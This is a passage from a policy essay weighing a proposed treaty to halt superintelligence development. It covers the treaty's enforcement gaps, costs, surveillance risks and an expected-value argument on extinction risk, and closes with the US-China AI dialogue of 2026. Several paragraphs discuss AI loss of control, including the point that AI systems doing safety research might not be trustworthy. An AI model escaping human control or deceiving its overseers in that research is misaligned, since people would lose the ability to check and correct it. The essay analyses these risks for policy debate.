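Others object that the treaty is too lenient, because it lets members keep working chips that they could misuse at short notice. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a member that cheated might need a decade to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues reply that monitoring and a willingness to act can make up for the shorter warning, and that people would lose too much without any AI chips. The reply is reasonable if members would act within days, but the Security Council's record on North Korea and Iran gives little reason to expect that.

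The treaty would also have major drawbacks even if everyone obeyed it. Its drafters concede that it would sacrifice useful AI abilities, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. Allowing existing models and specialised medical research would preserve some of the benefits, but not the treatments or discoveries that a more capable general model might have produced during decades of delay, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

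Hendrycks and colleagues give the strategic case for competing instead. They share the fear of losing control of superintelligence, but expect AI to become so important to military and economic strength that governments will pursue it anyway. They think voluntary pauses by companies cannot change this. A binding treaty differs from a voluntary pause, and it would at least avoid the complaint about the AI Kill Switch Act that American law does not bind Chinese developers. But the American and Chinese governments would each have to care more about safety from superintelligence than about the chance of getting it first, and neither has said that it does.

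The treaty could also give governments too much power. Two governments would decide which AI techniques everyone may use, and states would track researchers and large computers. An authoritarian government could use the same information against its critics. Scher and colleagues admit this risk but think the current course is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it is decades away or impossible, the surveillance would do real harm for little benefit.

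Scher and colleagues argue that the danger justifies the treaty. They say even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since governments spend heavily to prevent far smaller risks. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and all were guessing about something that has never happened.

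The treaty's value also depends on how much of the risk it would remove:

net benefit = (risk without the treaty − risk with it) × harm − costs

The treaty would still leave some risk, because a secret project could succeed or a Protective Action could start a war. Even so, with about 8.2 billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average. Anyone who accepts estimates of extinction risk near 10% should therefore be willing to give up a great deal for a treaty that might only partly work, but someone who thinks those estimates are little better than made up has no reason to accept this calculation. Better evidence about how dangerous new models are would do more to settle this disagreement than further work on the treaty's wording.

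Scher and colleagues also consider a shorter pause, during which AI systems would do much of the safety research. They think this might work but would be an irresponsible gamble, because researchers would have to trust the systems whose safety was in question. A treaty without an end date lets governments end the pause sooner if the problem proves easier than expected. But governments seldom give up emergency powers promptly, so the conditions for ending the pause deserve as much detail as the conditions for starting it. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for ending it, such as a safety field with years of proven success, but leave them open to debate.

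### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The United States and China began a formal exchange on AI in September 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The two governments agreed "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese statement called it AI. The American term therefore does not mean that the two sides agreed to discuss the kind of system that MIRI wants to prevent.

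Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the next steps on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week, around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November, and to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He also said they would keep competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

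None of these announced aims would limit training, count chips, admit inspectors or switch anything off. The incident channel could still help in an emergency, for example if American officials traced an attack to machines in China and needed someone there to act within hours. The Chinese government would decide whether to act.

Scher and colleagues put a secure channel of this kind in the second stage of a six-stage path to their treaty, along with yearly confidential reports on the most powerful AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations on a training ban and chip consolidation would begin in the third stage.
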